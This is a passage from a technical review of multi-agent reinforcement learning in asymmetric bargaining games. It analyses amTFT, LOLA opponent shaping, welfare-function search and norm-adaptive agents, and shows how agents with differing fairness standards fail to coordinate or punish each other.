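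### Coordination failure without defection

When a utilitarian player 1 is paired with an inequity-averse player 2, neither agent has a reason to punish the other under amTFT's rules, because a mismatched move lowers the payoff of the player who makes it. Player 2's debit is −1 in every round, and player 1's is −2, since it gets 0 instead of the 2 it would have got at Stravinsky. Both running totals keep falling, so they never reach the punishment threshold.

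Stastny and colleagues argue that agents should treat normative disagreement differently from defection. But amTFT can only continue its cooperative policy or punish, and neither option includes trying the partner's preferred concert.

Punishment would not have changed much in this game anyway. Stastny and colleagues describe a norm in which both players always go to Bach and respond to any deviation by continuing to go to Bach. Player 1 then behaves the same way whether it is cooperating or punishing, so its partner cannot tell from its moves which it is trying to do. If player 1 goes to Bach and its partner goes to Stravinsky, the partner gets 0, the lowest payoff in the game, whether or not player 1 has decided to punish it.

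The agents also had better information than real negotiators are likely to have, because Stastny and colleagues gave them a shared, correct model of the game, including each other's rewards. They point out that separate principals may train their agents on different simulators and that people often have reasons to misreport their preferences. The agents failed to coordinate even without these problems, which could make coordination harder still.

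### A learner without a welfare function

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed an algorithm, LOLA, that seemed to let agents discover reciprocity for themselves, so that a builder would not have to choose a standard for them. Foerster and colleagues objected that Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents reciprocate only because their designers coded reciprocity into them. A LOLA agent maximises its own reward but takes into account that its partner is learning too.

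Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two players' policies, and let ∇₁ and ∇₂ be the gradients with respect to them. A gradient is the direction in which a small change raises a quantity fastest. A naive learner treats its partner as fixed and moves its parameters a small step up its own gradient:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁

A LOLA agent instead tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), the value it would get after its partner's next learning step. It predicts this step by assuming that the partner is a naive learner, so that Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂. For small steps, the value is approximately V₁ + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁. Foerster and colleagues differentiate this with respect to θ₁, counting only the effect of θ₁ on the partner's step in the second term. The resulting update is

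θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The new term combines ∇₂V₁, which measures how a change in player 2's policy would affect player 1's reward, with ∇₁∇₂V₂, which measures how player 1's policy changes the direction in which player 2 learns. Player 1 therefore moves towards policies that lead player 2 to learn behaviour that benefits player 1, which researchers call opponent shaping. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, naive learners mostly learned to defect, whereas pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat.

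Stastny and colleagues trained 40 pairs of LOLA agents on asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. Each agent chose its move based on the previous round's actions. Nearly all pairs ended with outcomes close to (4, 1), (3, 1.5) or (2, 2). With such a short memory, a pair that coordinates can go to Bach every time, go to Stravinsky every time or alternate.

These outcomes are also optimal under the utilitarian, Nash and inequity-averse welfare functions, so Stastny and colleagues classify each LOLA pair by the function that it "implicitly" optimises. The label is convenient, but the LOLA update contains no sum of values, product or inequality penalty. A pair that alternates reached that outcome from its random starting parameters, without anyone choosing the Nash function for it.

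To measure cross-play, Stastny and colleagues drew 40 random pairings of agents from different runs.

| | Average payoffs | Share of rounds at the same concert |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 2.69, 1.34 | about 90% |
| Cross-play | 1.30, 0.70 | 45% |
| Each player tosses a private coin | 1.50, 0.75 | 50% |

The last column is calculated from the payoffs as before, and the coin-tossing row is added for comparison. On average, LOLA agents from different runs did slightly worse than two players who chose concerts at random. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, all the cross-play pairs cooperated.

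Stastny and colleagues suggest that LOLA agents may learn strategies like tit-for-tat, which punish any departure from the pattern they were trained on. The averages don't show whether this happened. If the three patterns were equally common and every agent stuck to its own, independently trained agents would choose the same option in 44% to 56% of rounds, depending on how often two alternating agents are in sync. The observed 45% is within that range, so it could have occurred without any punishment.

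This failure can occur without a normative disagreement between principals. One company could run the same code twice with the same rewards and get one pair of agents that always goes to Bach and another that always goes to Stravinsky. The usual tests wouldn't reveal the problem either. Stastny and colleagues selected training settings by how well agents did in self-play, where each run looks successful.

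### Agents that each expect to lead

Another weakness of LOLA is that its update assumes the partner is a naive learner, which is false when the partner also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) similarly traces LOLA's failures to agents that press ahead and count on their opponents to respond.

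A single round of the concert game is enough to show this. Let p be the probability that player 1 chooses Bach and q the probability that player 2 does, and let each player adjust its own probability directly. The LOLA updates are then proportional to

player 1: (6q − 2) + 3η(6p − 2)

player 2: (3p − 2) + 6η(3q − 2)

A naive learner would follow the first bracket in each line. Two naive learners that start at p = q = 1/2 and take small, equal steps initially move apart, but player 2 soon reverses direction and both settle on Bach. With η = 1/3, two LOLA agents starting from the same point end with player 1 certain to choose Bach and player 2 certain to choose Stravinsky, so both get 0. At that point, player 1's naive term is −2, which would push it towards Stravinsky, but its shaping term is +4. Player 2's naive term is +1, which would push it towards Bach, but its shaping term is −4. Neither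 agent moves because the shaping term, which accounts for the other player's predicted move towards the agent's own choice, outweighs the naive term.

*The Danger Of Arrogance* (Levi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a general account of such failures. It shows that many opponent-shaping algorithms approximate a Stackelberg strategy, which is the best choice for a player who commits first and whose partner then plays its own best reply. LOLA replaces that best reply with a single learning step. Assuming that the partner will follow works well when it does, but causes problems when both players try to lead.

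Levi and colleagues call a game non-coincidental if the players' Stackelberg strategies do not form a Nash equilibrium. Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky is one such game. As leader, player 1 would choose Bach and expect 4, while player 2 would choose Stravinsky and expect 2. If both lead, they get (0, 0), and either could have done better by following.

Levi and colleagues' main example is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or drive straight. If one swerves, the driver who goes straight gets 1 and the other gets −1. If neither swerves, both get −100. A leader drives straight, so two leaders crash. They call the difference between what a leader expects and what it gets when both lead the "arrogance penalty", which is 101 in Chicken. In the concert game it would be 4 for player 1 and 2 for player 2.

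### Searching over welfare functions

Levi and colleagues propose that each player should still assume that its partner will reply selfishly, but should choose its own strategy to maximise a welfare function. They call the result a welfare equilibrium. If the welfare function is the player's own reward, this gives the Stackelberg strategy. They also consider the egalitarian minimum, min(R₁, R₂), and a "fairness" function, −|R₁ − R₂|, where R₁ and R₂ are the players' rewards.

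No single function worked in all the games. In Chicken, two egalitarian players swerve about 99% of the time and get −0.011 each, which is far better than crashing. In a symmetric Bach or Stravinsky with payoffs of (2, 1) and (1, 2), the egalitarian function ranks the two concerts equally, because the smaller payoff is 1 at both. The fairness function gives each player 0.667, which is equal and better than 0, but less than the 1 each would get at its less preferred concert.

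Levi and colleagues also constructed an asymmetric case, the Eagle Game, which resembles the asymmetric concert game. The players can coordinate on (4, 1) or (2, 3), and both do worse if they fail to coordinate. If both maximise their own reward, they get (−4, −1), and if both use the fairness function, they get (0, 0). Two egalitarian players reach (2, 3), but this requires compatible functions. If player 1 maximises its own reward and player 2 is egalitarian, the outcome is again (−4, −1).

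Levi and colleagues developed Welfare Function Search (WelFuSe) to choose a function in practice. The agent starts with a short list of welfare functions and plays many copies of the game in parallel, randomly assigning a function to each copy. In each copy, an opponent-shaping algorithm tries to maximise the assigned function, and the agent records its own final reward. For each copy in the next episode, the agent draws one recorded reward at random for each function and assigns the function with the highest drawn reward. All strategies reset between episodes, so only the distribution of functions carries over.

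Levi and colleagues tested this in Chicken with a variant of LOLA, using 100 copies and 1,000 learning steps per episode. Against a naive learner, WelFuSe soon settled on maximising its own reward and did as well as the LOLA variant alone. When two WelFuSe agents played each other, both gave up that function for a mixture of the egalitarian and fairness functions and avoided the crash. Each agent chose selfishly, keeping whichever functions had earned it the most reward.

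It is less clear that the search would resolve a dispute over the concerts. In a single round of asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, player 1 goes to Bach if it maximises its own reward and to Stravinsky if it is egalitarian. Player 2 goes to Stravinsky in both cases, and under the fairness function it would choose Bach at most a third of the time. Player 1 therefore does best to give way, and the search should lead to (2, 2). If the utilitarian sum is added to the list, player 2 has a function that selects Bach. Choosing a welfare function then amounts to choosing a concert, so the players face the original game again. Whoever writes the list therefore largely determines who gives way.

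Reward units cause a similar difficulty. Levi and colleagues note that their egalitarian and fairness functions change if one player's rewards are rescaled. They suggest subtracting the reward each player would expect as leader, then dividing by that player's arrogance penalty. In the concert game this turns the payoffs into V₁/4 − 1 and V₂/2 − 1. Maximising the smaller of these gives both players the same fraction of their expected rewards as leader, 4 and 2, as the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule does. In a repeated game that means half Bach and half Stravinsky. In a single round, both concerts have a minimum of −1/2, so the rescaled function ranks them equally.

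WelFuSe also requires both agents to keep learning over many episodes with the same partner. Negotiators that two companies train separately and then freeze would not meet this requirement.

### Opponent shaping since 2025

No opponent-shaping study from 2025 or 2026 seems to report cross-play in an asymmetric bargaining problem. The closest is a tournament in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They trained a neural network to produce an agent's learning updates from the agent's own experience and payoffs, and tested this agent, DUOS, against established shaping algorithms. The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, Stag Hunt, the Coin Game and Matching Pennies. The first four games are symmetric, and Matching Pennies is zero-sum, so its players have nothing to cooperate on.

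The results nevertheless fit the pattern of the 2021 experiments. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DUOS agents from different training runs learned to cooperate about as well as copies from the same run. In Chicken, two of the other algorithms, M-FOS and SHAPER, kept driving straight. DUOS did not yield, and most of these encounters ended in crashes. In this version of Chicken, each player gets 3 when both swerve, but DUOS averaged 1.52 per round in the full tournament and 1.81 without SHAPER. Lee and colleagues suggest that M-FOS and SHAPER mainly learned to exploit because they had trained only against naive learners.

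Other recent work has improved shaping without testing this problem. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that LOLA and a related method share a mechanism, and proves that its own algorithm preserves Nash equilibria. That guarantee doesn't help the concert-goers choose between Bach and Stravinsky, because meeting at either concert is an equilibrium. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language-model agents can exploit opponents with a range of starting policies, but it trains a new shaper for each opponent, so the two agents are not independently trained.

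Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) come closer to what strangers would need in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They train agents against a varied population of partners and find that the agents learn to work out a good reply during the game, without built-in assumptions about how the partner learns. In the concert game, such an agent might notice that its partner always goes to Stravinsky and join it there. This would end the mismatch, but it would also let a partner get its preferred concert by refusing to switch.

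## Fair-minded play punished as defection in an asymmetric Coin Game

In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, agents with different standards fail to coordinate but never punish each other, because a player only loses by going to a different concert from its partner. The ordinary Coin Game tempts players to defect, but all four standards lead to much the same play there. Stastny and colleagues combined conflicting standards with the temptation to defect in the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game, where a player can gain by departing from its partner's target and may also have a fair-minded reason to do so.

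### Two coins and two targets

A red player and a blue player move around a grid on which two coins appear at a time. One is a cooperation coin, which the players can take only by stepping onto it together. The other is a disagreement coin, which only the player of the same colour can take. Both players benefit from the cooperation coin, but one benefits more. Stastny and colleagues set the rewards so that their total is highest if the players always take the cooperation coin.

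In a simplified version of the game, played in rounds, the cooperation coin might be worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, for example. Player 2 can instead take a disagreement coin worth 2 to itself and nothing to player 1. Sharing the cooperation coin yields a total of 4 and the disagreement coin yields only 2, so the utilitarian rule always selects sharing. But player 2 then earns a third as much as player 1, and it could double its reward for the round by taking the disagreement coin.

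The inequity-averse standard subtracts a penalty for the gap between the players' running totals, so its target can differ. The table compares three patterns of play, assuming half of each running total carries over to the next round (γλ = 1/2).

| Player 2 takes its own coin | Average payoffs | Total | Average gap | Welfare if β = 1/2 | Welfare if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3, 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
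| Every third round | 2, 1.33 | 3.33 | 1.71 | 2.48 | 1.62 |
| Every second round | 1.5, 1.5 | 3 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 1.67 |

Of these patterns, the standard gives its highest ranking to the second if β = 1/2 and to the third if β = 1. It does so only because the running totals carry over points from earlier rounds. Either coin puts one player 2 points ahead for that round, so without carry-over, player 2's coin would lower the total and leave the average gap unchanged. With carry-over, player 2's coin offsets the lead player 1 has built up. The standard is also impartial, since swapping the players' names would not change any of these figures.

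### How a fair share becomes a debit

Suppose player 1 is an amTFT agent with the utilitarian target, and player 2 follows the inequity-averse target with β = 1/2. For two rounds they share the cooperation coin, as both targets prescribe. In the third round, player 2 follows its target and takes its own coin.

Player 1's cooperative policy prescribed sharing, which would have given player 2 a reward of 1. Player 2 received 2 by taking the coin, so the debit is 1. If the threshold T is zero, player 1 begins to punish.

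The harshest punishment in this game is to wait. Player 2 can't take the cooperation coin alone and can never take a disagreement coin of player 1's colour. So if no new coins appear until someone takes one, player 1 can leave player 2 with nothing to collect by refusing to pick up its own coin, and both players get 0. In each round of waiting, player 2 loses the 1 it would have earned by sharing, so with α just above 1 and patient players, player 1 waits for two rounds before it returns to the cooperation coin.

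If player 2 then starts its pattern again, the players repeat a cycle of two shared coins, one coin for player 2 and two rounds of waiting. Player 1 averages 1.2 and player 2 averages 0.8. They would have averaged 3 and 1 under player 1's target, or 2 and 1.33 under player 2's, so both do worse than under either target.

Even if player 2 is also an amTFT agent, it won't retaliate. Player 1 gives up 3 points in every round that it waits, so player 2 calculates a debit of −3 and finds no defection. The punishment doesn't escalate, but player 2 continues with its plan and triggers the next punishment.

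A selfish player 2 would differ from the fair-minded one only in how often it takes its own coin. An agent that punishes the first positive debit reacts before it can observe this difference.

Stastny and colleagues report that their trained amTFT agents punished some of their partners' moves as defections, even though those moves served an impartial welfare function.

If the standards are swapped, neither player mistakes the other's play for defection. Player 1 is now inequity-averse and steps aside every third round so that player 2 can take its own coin, while the utilitarian player 2 waits at the cooperation coin. Both lose as a result, so both debits are negative and neither punishes. They lose little if player 1 soon rejoins player 2 at the cooperation coin, but they could be stuck for a long time if player 1 keeps waiting for player 2 to take its own coin.

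### The normalised score

Average rewards from different games are hard to compare, and a single welfare function would prejudge the question of which outcome counts as cooperative. Stastny and colleagues therefore score a pair of policies π by the welfare function that is most favourable to it:

score(π) = max over w in W of [ w(π) − w(π_d) ] / [ w(π*_w) − w(π_d) ]

W is the set of welfare functions used in the experiment. For each function w in W, π*_w is the pair of policies that maximises w, while π_d is a pair that represents a failure to cooperate. In the asymmetric Coin Game, π_d gives both players 0, the result of perfect punishment. A pair scores 1 if it is optimal under at least one function in W, and 0 if it does no better than π_d under any of them.

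In the concert game, for example, always going to Bach and always going to Stravinsky both score 1, because the score measures whether the players cooperated, not who benefited. The score also depends on which functions the experimenters include in W. W contains only the utilitarian and inequity-averse functions, so a pair that alternates between the concerts scores less than 1, although the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both select alternation.

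### Cross-play between fixed standards

Stastny and colleagues trained amTFT agents on the asymmetric Coin Game for 4,000 episodes of 100 steps and paired agents from separate runs. These are the scores of the agents that had a single, fixed standard:

| | Column player utilitarian | Column player inequity-averse |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player utilitarian** | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| **Row player inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 |

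Pairs with matching standards scored high, as in the concert game. When the standards differed, the score depended almost entirely on which player held which standard. One assignment scored 0.12. Since the score uses the more favourable of the two welfare functions, these pairs can have collected at most about 12% of the largest possible total reward. The opposite assignment scored 0.92, higher than pairs of utilitarian agents did. In the concert game, both assignments had scored 0.

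The misreading described above would explain the difference if the row player benefits more from the cooperation coin. The 0.12 would then come from a favoured utilitarian agent that punishes its partner for taking the other coin, and the 0.92 from a favoured agent that was willing to let its partner take that coin and so did not punish it for doing so.

Stastny and colleagues don't say which player the rows represent, however, so the reverse is possible. If so, the 0.12 would come from a favoured player stepping aside for a partner who never takes the coin, so that both wait. But then the favoured utilitarian agents and their inequity-averse partners would have scored 0.92, so punishment could have lowered their score only a little. The first explanation therefore seems more likely. A count of the punishments in each pairing, or the two players' separate rewards, would show which explanation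 is right.

It is harder to explain why two utilitarian agents scored only 0.82, against 0.95 for two inequity-averse ones. Agents from different runs may sometimes make mistakes, such as reaching the cooperation coin at different times, and a utilitarian agent may be quicker to treat a partner's mistake as a defection. The two scores may also come from different welfare functions, in which case a gap of this size means little. The table of scores has no standard errors.

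### Why the failure was so severe

Occasional short punishments cannot explain a score of 0.12, because the cycle with two rounds of waiting still scores about 0.57 in the simplified game. Player 1 would have to wait about 20 rounds after each of player 2's coins to lower the score to 0.12. The trained agents may have punished for that long, or they may have misjudged each other's moves much more often than in the example.

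The way the agents punished probably contributed to the score of 0.12, along with the disagreement about fairness. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's original design, an agent punishes by playing selfishly. Stastny and colleagues instead trained a punishment policy that minimises the partner's reward, even if this lowers the punisher's own. A selfish punisher in this game would keep collecting its own disagreement coins, and each time new coins appeared, the partner might get one of its own colour. Both would then earn something during the punishment, so agents with selfish punishment policies might have scored considerably higher. But selfish punishment would also deter real defectors less, so a builder might still prefer the harsher policy.

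The experiment with LOLA, the learning algorithm without an explicit welfare function, provides little further evidence because it doesn't test what happens when agents disagree about fairness in this game. In the concert game, LOLA pairs had reached three different outcomes. In the asymmetric Coin Game, Stastny and colleagues discarded runs in which neither agent became competent at picking up coins, and found that most of the remaining pairs had settled near the egalitarian outcome. To get two groups to compare, they labelled the pairs that were slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome "utilitarian". Agents from different groups did not fail much more often than agents from the same group, as one would expect if their targets were nearly the same.

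### A worst case for unforgiving agents

How badly could two agents do if each of them follows a sensible standard and never forgives? Stastny and colleagues answer this with a proposition about minimax payoffs. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff that its partner can hold it to by fixing one action, if the player makes its best reply. The proposition concerns two welfare functions, w for player 1 and w′ for player 2, and has these assumptions:

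- The players repeat a single game, so that nothing changes between rounds except what they remember.
- The game is an asymmetric bargaining problem, and each welfare function has a maximum that is an equilibrium.
- If one player follows a policy that is optimal for w and the other a policy that is optimal for w′, some other outcome would be better for both.
- Each welfare function has an optimal pair of policies that doesn't randomise.
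- Each player's minimax payoff is strictly lower than its payoff under the standard it prefers.

Under these assumptions, there is one policy that maximises w and another that maximises w′ such that, if player 1 uses the first and player 2 the second, both players eventually get no more than their minimax payoffs for the rest of the game.

The proof constructs policies in which each player follows its part of its own target until its partner first departs from that target, then always plays the action that minimizes the partner's best possible reward. Since the two targets differ, one player must at some point take an action that the other's target doesn't allow, and the other switches to punishment. The first player then gets at most its minimax payoff, which is less than it would get under its own target, so it must eventually observe a departure too. Once both have switched, each gets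 at most its minimax payoff.

The Prisoner's Dilemma with unequal players, where the egalitarian target has player 2 defect every other round, shows how quickly this can happen.

| Round | Player 1 (utilitarian) | Player 2 (egalitarian) | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 6, 2 |
| 2 | cooperates | defects, as planned | 0, 4 |
| 3 | defects, as punishment | cooperates, as planned | 7, 0 |
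| 4 onwards | defects | defects, as punishment | 1, 1 |

Both minimax payoffs in this game are 1, so each player gets 1 from the fourth round on. In other games, a player can get less than its minimax payoff, because its punishment may not be its best reply. In the concert game, the minimax payoffs are 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. But a utilitarian player 1 punishes by going to Bach and an egalitarian player 2 punishes by going to Stravinsky, so both get 0.

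The proposition is that such policies exist, and other policies that maximise the same welfare functions may do much better. But a builder has no reason, from the welfare function alone, to avoid the unforgiving ones. In self-play, two agents with the same target never depart from it if they make no mistakes, so they never punish each other, and making the punishment permanent doesn't lower their payoffs.

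A forgiving agent satisfies all five assumptions about the game but doesn't follow the policy constructed in the proof, which punishes forever after a single departure. An amTFT agent, by contrast, can tolerate small debits and returns to cooperation after k steps. This helps in the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, where the cycle of forgiving punishments described earlier gave each player an average of 1.8 per round instead of 1. The asymmetric Coin Game is outside the proposition's scope because the positions of players and coins change from step to step, but the agents that scored 0.12 there were designed to forgive. They resumed cooperation after each punishment but still judged their partners by their own targets.

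## Agents that accept more than one standard

An agent that judges its partner only by its own target cannot tell whether the partner is cheating or has a different idea of fairness. Stastny and colleagues propose agents that accept several standards and can switch between them during a game.

### Norms and norm-adaptive policies

Stastny and colleagues first define what such an agent switches between. For each player i, a norm specifies a set of policies that comply with it, a test pᵢ that takes everything the player has observed and returns true if someone has deviated, and a set of punishment policies. A policy πᵢ is compatible with the norm if, after every history h,

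πᵢ(h) = what a complying policy would do, if pᵢ(h) is false

πᵢ(h) = what a punishment policy would do, if pᵢ(h) is true

Because the test is part of the norm, two agents with the same target can follow different norms. In the Coins experiment, for example, amTFT and the grim-trigger agent had the same cooperative policy but different tests.

Norms can also cover more than how to divide gains. Players who lack information may disagree about what a reasonable player should believe, and the definition allows norms about that. In the experiments, though, the norms differ only in their welfare function.

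A norm-adaptive policy needs a set of at least two norms and a function that assigns one of them to every possible history. Each norm must be assigned to at least one history. After any history, the policy acts as some policy compatible with the assigned norm would.

This definition doesn't require the agent to respond to its partner. An agent is still norm-adaptive if it follows a utilitarian norm in odd rounds and an egalitarian norm in even rounds, whatever its partner does. Whether a norm-adaptive agent can resolve a disagreement therefore depends on how it chooses between its norms.

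### An adaptive version of tit-for-tat

Stastny and colleagues' example of a norm-adaptive agent is amTFT(W), where W is now the set of welfare functions that the agent accepts. The agent starts with one function from W, chosen at random or by preference, and follows the matching cooperative policy. It then responds to unexpected behaviour in two stages:

1. If the partner seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent draws a new function from W and doesn't punish.
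2. If the agent detects defection instead, it punishes as the original amTFT would.

Unlike the original algorithm, this one can change its own target, as the agents in the concert game needed to do. Stastny and colleagues describe it as a more general variant of a method Boutilier proposed in 1999 for pure coordination games.

Suppose both concert-goers accept the utilitarian and the inequity-averse function, notice any mismatch after one round, and redraw with equal probabilities. Their first choices match half the time, and each redraw gives them another even chance, so on average they miss each other once before settling on a concert. Over 100 rounds, this lowers their average payoffs by about 1%, to roughly (2.97, 1.49), given that they are equally likely to settle on either concert.

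The redraw has to be random. If both agents responded to a mismatch by switching to the other function, player 1 would move to Stravinsky as player 2 moved to Bach, and they would remain mismatched.

In experiments with the repeated concert game, agents whose sets of accepted functions overlapped came close to the Pareto frontier. Agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no function in common.

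### Results in the asymmetric Coin Game

The adaptive agent can also withhold punishment, an advantage that matters more in the asymmetric Coin Game. In the simplified version described earlier, a fixed utilitarian player 1 punishes an inequity-averse player 2 for taking its own coin every third round. An adaptive player 1 finds that the inequity-averse standard prescribes this move, so it doesn't punish, and the players receive average payoffs of (2, 1.33). Player 1 doesn't have to draw the right function to get this result, because it receives nothing in the third round wherever it moves.

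A selfish player 2 could get the same 1.33 by copying the pattern, since player 1 observes only what its partner does. But if player 2 took its own coin every round, its behaviour would fit neither standard, and player 1 would punish it. By accepting a second standard, player 1 lets a selfish partner get as much as a sincere follower of that standard would.

Stastny and colleagues report these cross-play scores for the full game, where 1 means that a pair is optimal under at least one of the two welfare functions:

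| | Column player utilitarian | Column player inequity-averse | Column player accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row player utilitarian** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Row player inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Row player accepts both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Pairs with at least one adaptive agent scored between 0.69 and 0.95. Almost all of the improvement came from the pairing that had scored 0.12, since the other fixed pairings already did well. In that pairing, making the row player adaptive raised the score to 0.91, while making the column player adaptive raised it to only 0.69.

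This fits the more likely explanation of the 0.12, that the row player benefits more from the cooperation coin and punishes its partner for taking the other one. An adaptive row player stops punishing. If only the column player adapts, it may still provoke punishment while it follows the inequity-averse standard.

Because the scores ignore how the pairs divided the gains, they can't show whether the adaptive agents paid for the improvement.

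### Announcing acceptable standards

Adaptive agents find a common standard by trial and error. In their 2021 working draft, Stastny and colleagues describe a protocol that finds one before play begins. Each builder trains an amTFT policy for every welfare function that its agent will accept, and the agents then announce their sets of acceptable functions. If the sets overlap, the protocol draws one function uniformly at random from the overlap, and both agents follow it. If they don't, each agent falls back on a default policy.

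In the draft's example, player 1's default is utilitarian and player 2's is inequity-averse. The table gives the average payoffs in repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky for each pair of announcements.

| | Player 2 announces utilitarian | Player 2 announces inequity-averse | Player 2 announces both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 announces utilitarian** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 announces inequity-averse** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
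| **Player 1 announces both** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

The draft's text gives the payoffs from failure as (1.0, 0.3), but the defaults should produce the zeros in its table, since player 1 goes to Bach and player 2 goes to Stravinsky.

Stastny and colleagues compare this with a pure coordination game, where announcing both options is never worse than announcing one, and is better if the partner insists on the other. In the concert game, a flexible player 1 gets 3 with a flexible partner but could have had 4 by announcing only the utilitarian function.

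### The announcement game as Chicken

Stastny and colleagues observe that mutual flexibility isn't an equilibrium, but they don't work out what the players should do instead. We can do so from the table. Player 1 never does better by announcing only the inequity-averse function than by announcing both, and the same goes for player 2 and the utilitarian function. If we remove those announcements, each player either insists on its preferred function or accepts both:

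| | Player 2 insists | Player 2 is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 insists** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 is flexible** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

This is a game of Chicken. Each player does best if it insists and its partner is flexible, less well if both are flexible, worse if it is flexible and its partner insists, and worst if both insist. In each of the two equilibria without randomisation, one player insists and the other is flexible. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which it insists, so the players face another bargaining problem.

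In another equilibrium, both players randomise. If player 2 insists with probability q, player 1 expects 4(1 − q) from insisting and 2q + 3(1 − q) from being flexible. These are equal at q = 1/3. If player 1 insists with probability r, player 2 expects 2(1 − r) from insisting and r + 1.5(1 − r) from being flexible, which are equal at r = 1/3. Both players therefore insist a third of the time, and they fail to agree with probability 1/9. Their expected payoffs are about (2.67, 1.33), compared with (3, 1.5) if both were flexible.

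That is still much better than choosing concerts without the protocol. In the mixed equilibrium of a single round of the concert game, the players choose different concerts with probability 5/9, and their expected payoffs are only half as large, at (1.33, 0.67). The protocol helps because two flexible players always coordinate, whereas without it two players who are each willing to go to either concert can still choose different ones.

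The same arithmetic qualifies two of Stastny and colleagues' claims. They write that replacing a fixed agent with one that also accepts other standards makes neither player worse off. That is true if the partner has a single fixed standard, but if the partner is flexible, becoming flexible lowers player 1's payoff from 4 to 3. Stastny and colleagues also argue that players who foresee bargaining failure have an incentive to accept more than their favourite function. With the payoffs in the table, this incentive exists only if a player expects the partner to insist with a probability of more than 1/3.

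The timing of the announcements also matters. If player 2 heard player 1's announcement before making its own, player 1 would do best to announce only the utilitarian function. Player 2 would then have to choose between a payoff of 1 and nothing, much like the seller in Schelling's house-buying example.

### Robustness against exploitability

Stastny and colleagues see this as an instance of a general trade-off between robustness and exploitability. A flexible agent can cooperate with partners who follow various standards, but a partner can get its own preferred outcome by refusing to adapt. For example, an agent that accepts both functions ends up at Stravinsky whenever its partner accepts only the inequity-averse one.

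Exploitation in this sense is milder than what a defector does to an unconditional cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A flexible player 1 gets 2 when its partner insists, but would get 0 if it insisted too. And if every standard on the list is impartial, a partner can't exploit the agent's flexibility to obtain an outcome that no impartial rule would recommend, such as (1, 11) in the game where (15, 10) was available.

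A partner need not insist outright in order to exploit an adaptive agent. It can also redraw its preferred function more often. Suppose again that the players redraw after every mismatch, but with unequal probabilities, which they also use for their first choice:

| Player 1 draws utilitarian | Player 2 draws utilitarian | Average number of mismatched rounds | Chance of settling on Bach |
|---|---|---|---|
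| 50% | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 75% | 50% | 1 | 75% |
| 75% | 25% | 1.7 | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 4.6 | 50% |
| 99% | 1% | 49.5 | 50% |

If only player 1 favours its own function, it settles on Bach more often and loses no more rounds than before. Player 2 can restore the even chance by favouring its own function equally, but then both lose more rounds to mismatches. If each keeps responding by favouring its own function more strongly, every step makes sense for the player who takes it, but they end up close to two fixed agents that never coordinate.

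There is some evidence that learning agents discover how to exploit adaptive ones. Weis and colleagues trained new agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against agents that had already learned to work out a good reply to their partner during a game. The new agents learned extortion, which gave them a larger share of the reward because their partners adapted to them. When two of these extortionate agents trained against each other, their attempts to shape each other's behaviour pushed both towards cooperation.

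That second result may not carry over to the concert game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is an obvious compromise between two extorters. Two agents that each try to pull the other to a different concert have no such compromise, and could behave more like the leaders who both drive straight in Chicken.

### A limit on what unexploitable agents can earn

In an appendix, Stastny and colleagues try to quantify the trade-off. They consider two welfare functions, w and w′, and for each one a pair of policies that maximises it and is a Nash equilibrium. They call these pairs π^w and π^w′. Player 1 follows its part of π^w and player 2 follows its part of π^w′, and they assume that some other outcome would be better for both. They claim that each player i then gets at most

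min{ V_i(π^w), V_i(π^w′) }

which is the lower of its payoffs under the two targets. In the concert game, this is 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. The players would average exactly (2, 1) if they met at Bach in a third of the rounds, met at Stravinsky in another third, and missed each other in the rest.

Agents can do much better than the (0, 0) that fixed agents got and still stay within the limit. But if the limit is correct, policies that exceed it against a partner with another standard can't be part of these equilibria. Stastny and colleagues conclude that such policies are exploitable, even if the agents can communicate reliably. The announcement game fits this conclusion, since two flexible players get (3, 1.5) and either could then gain by insisting.

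The proof uses the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Suppose player 1 is utilitarian and player 2 is inequity-averse. Player 1 would get 2 by complying with player 2's target. If its utilitarian policy earned more than 2 against the same partner, player 1 would have a reason to abandon player 2's target, so the inequity-averse pair would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, player 2 can't get more than the 1 it would get by complying with player 1's target. So when each player holds the standard it prefers, their payoffs can't exceed (2, 1).

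But the argument doesn't work if each holds the other's. What equilibrium implies in general is only that

V₁(π₁^w, π₂^w′) ≤ V₁(π^w′)

V₂(π₁^w, π₂^w′) ≤ V₂(π^w)

Under these inequalities, neither player can get more than it would by complying with its partner's target. If player 1 is inequity-averse and player 2 is utilitarian, complying would give player 1 a payoff of 4 and player 2 a payoff of 2. These are their highest possible payoffs in the game, so the inequalities rule nothing out.

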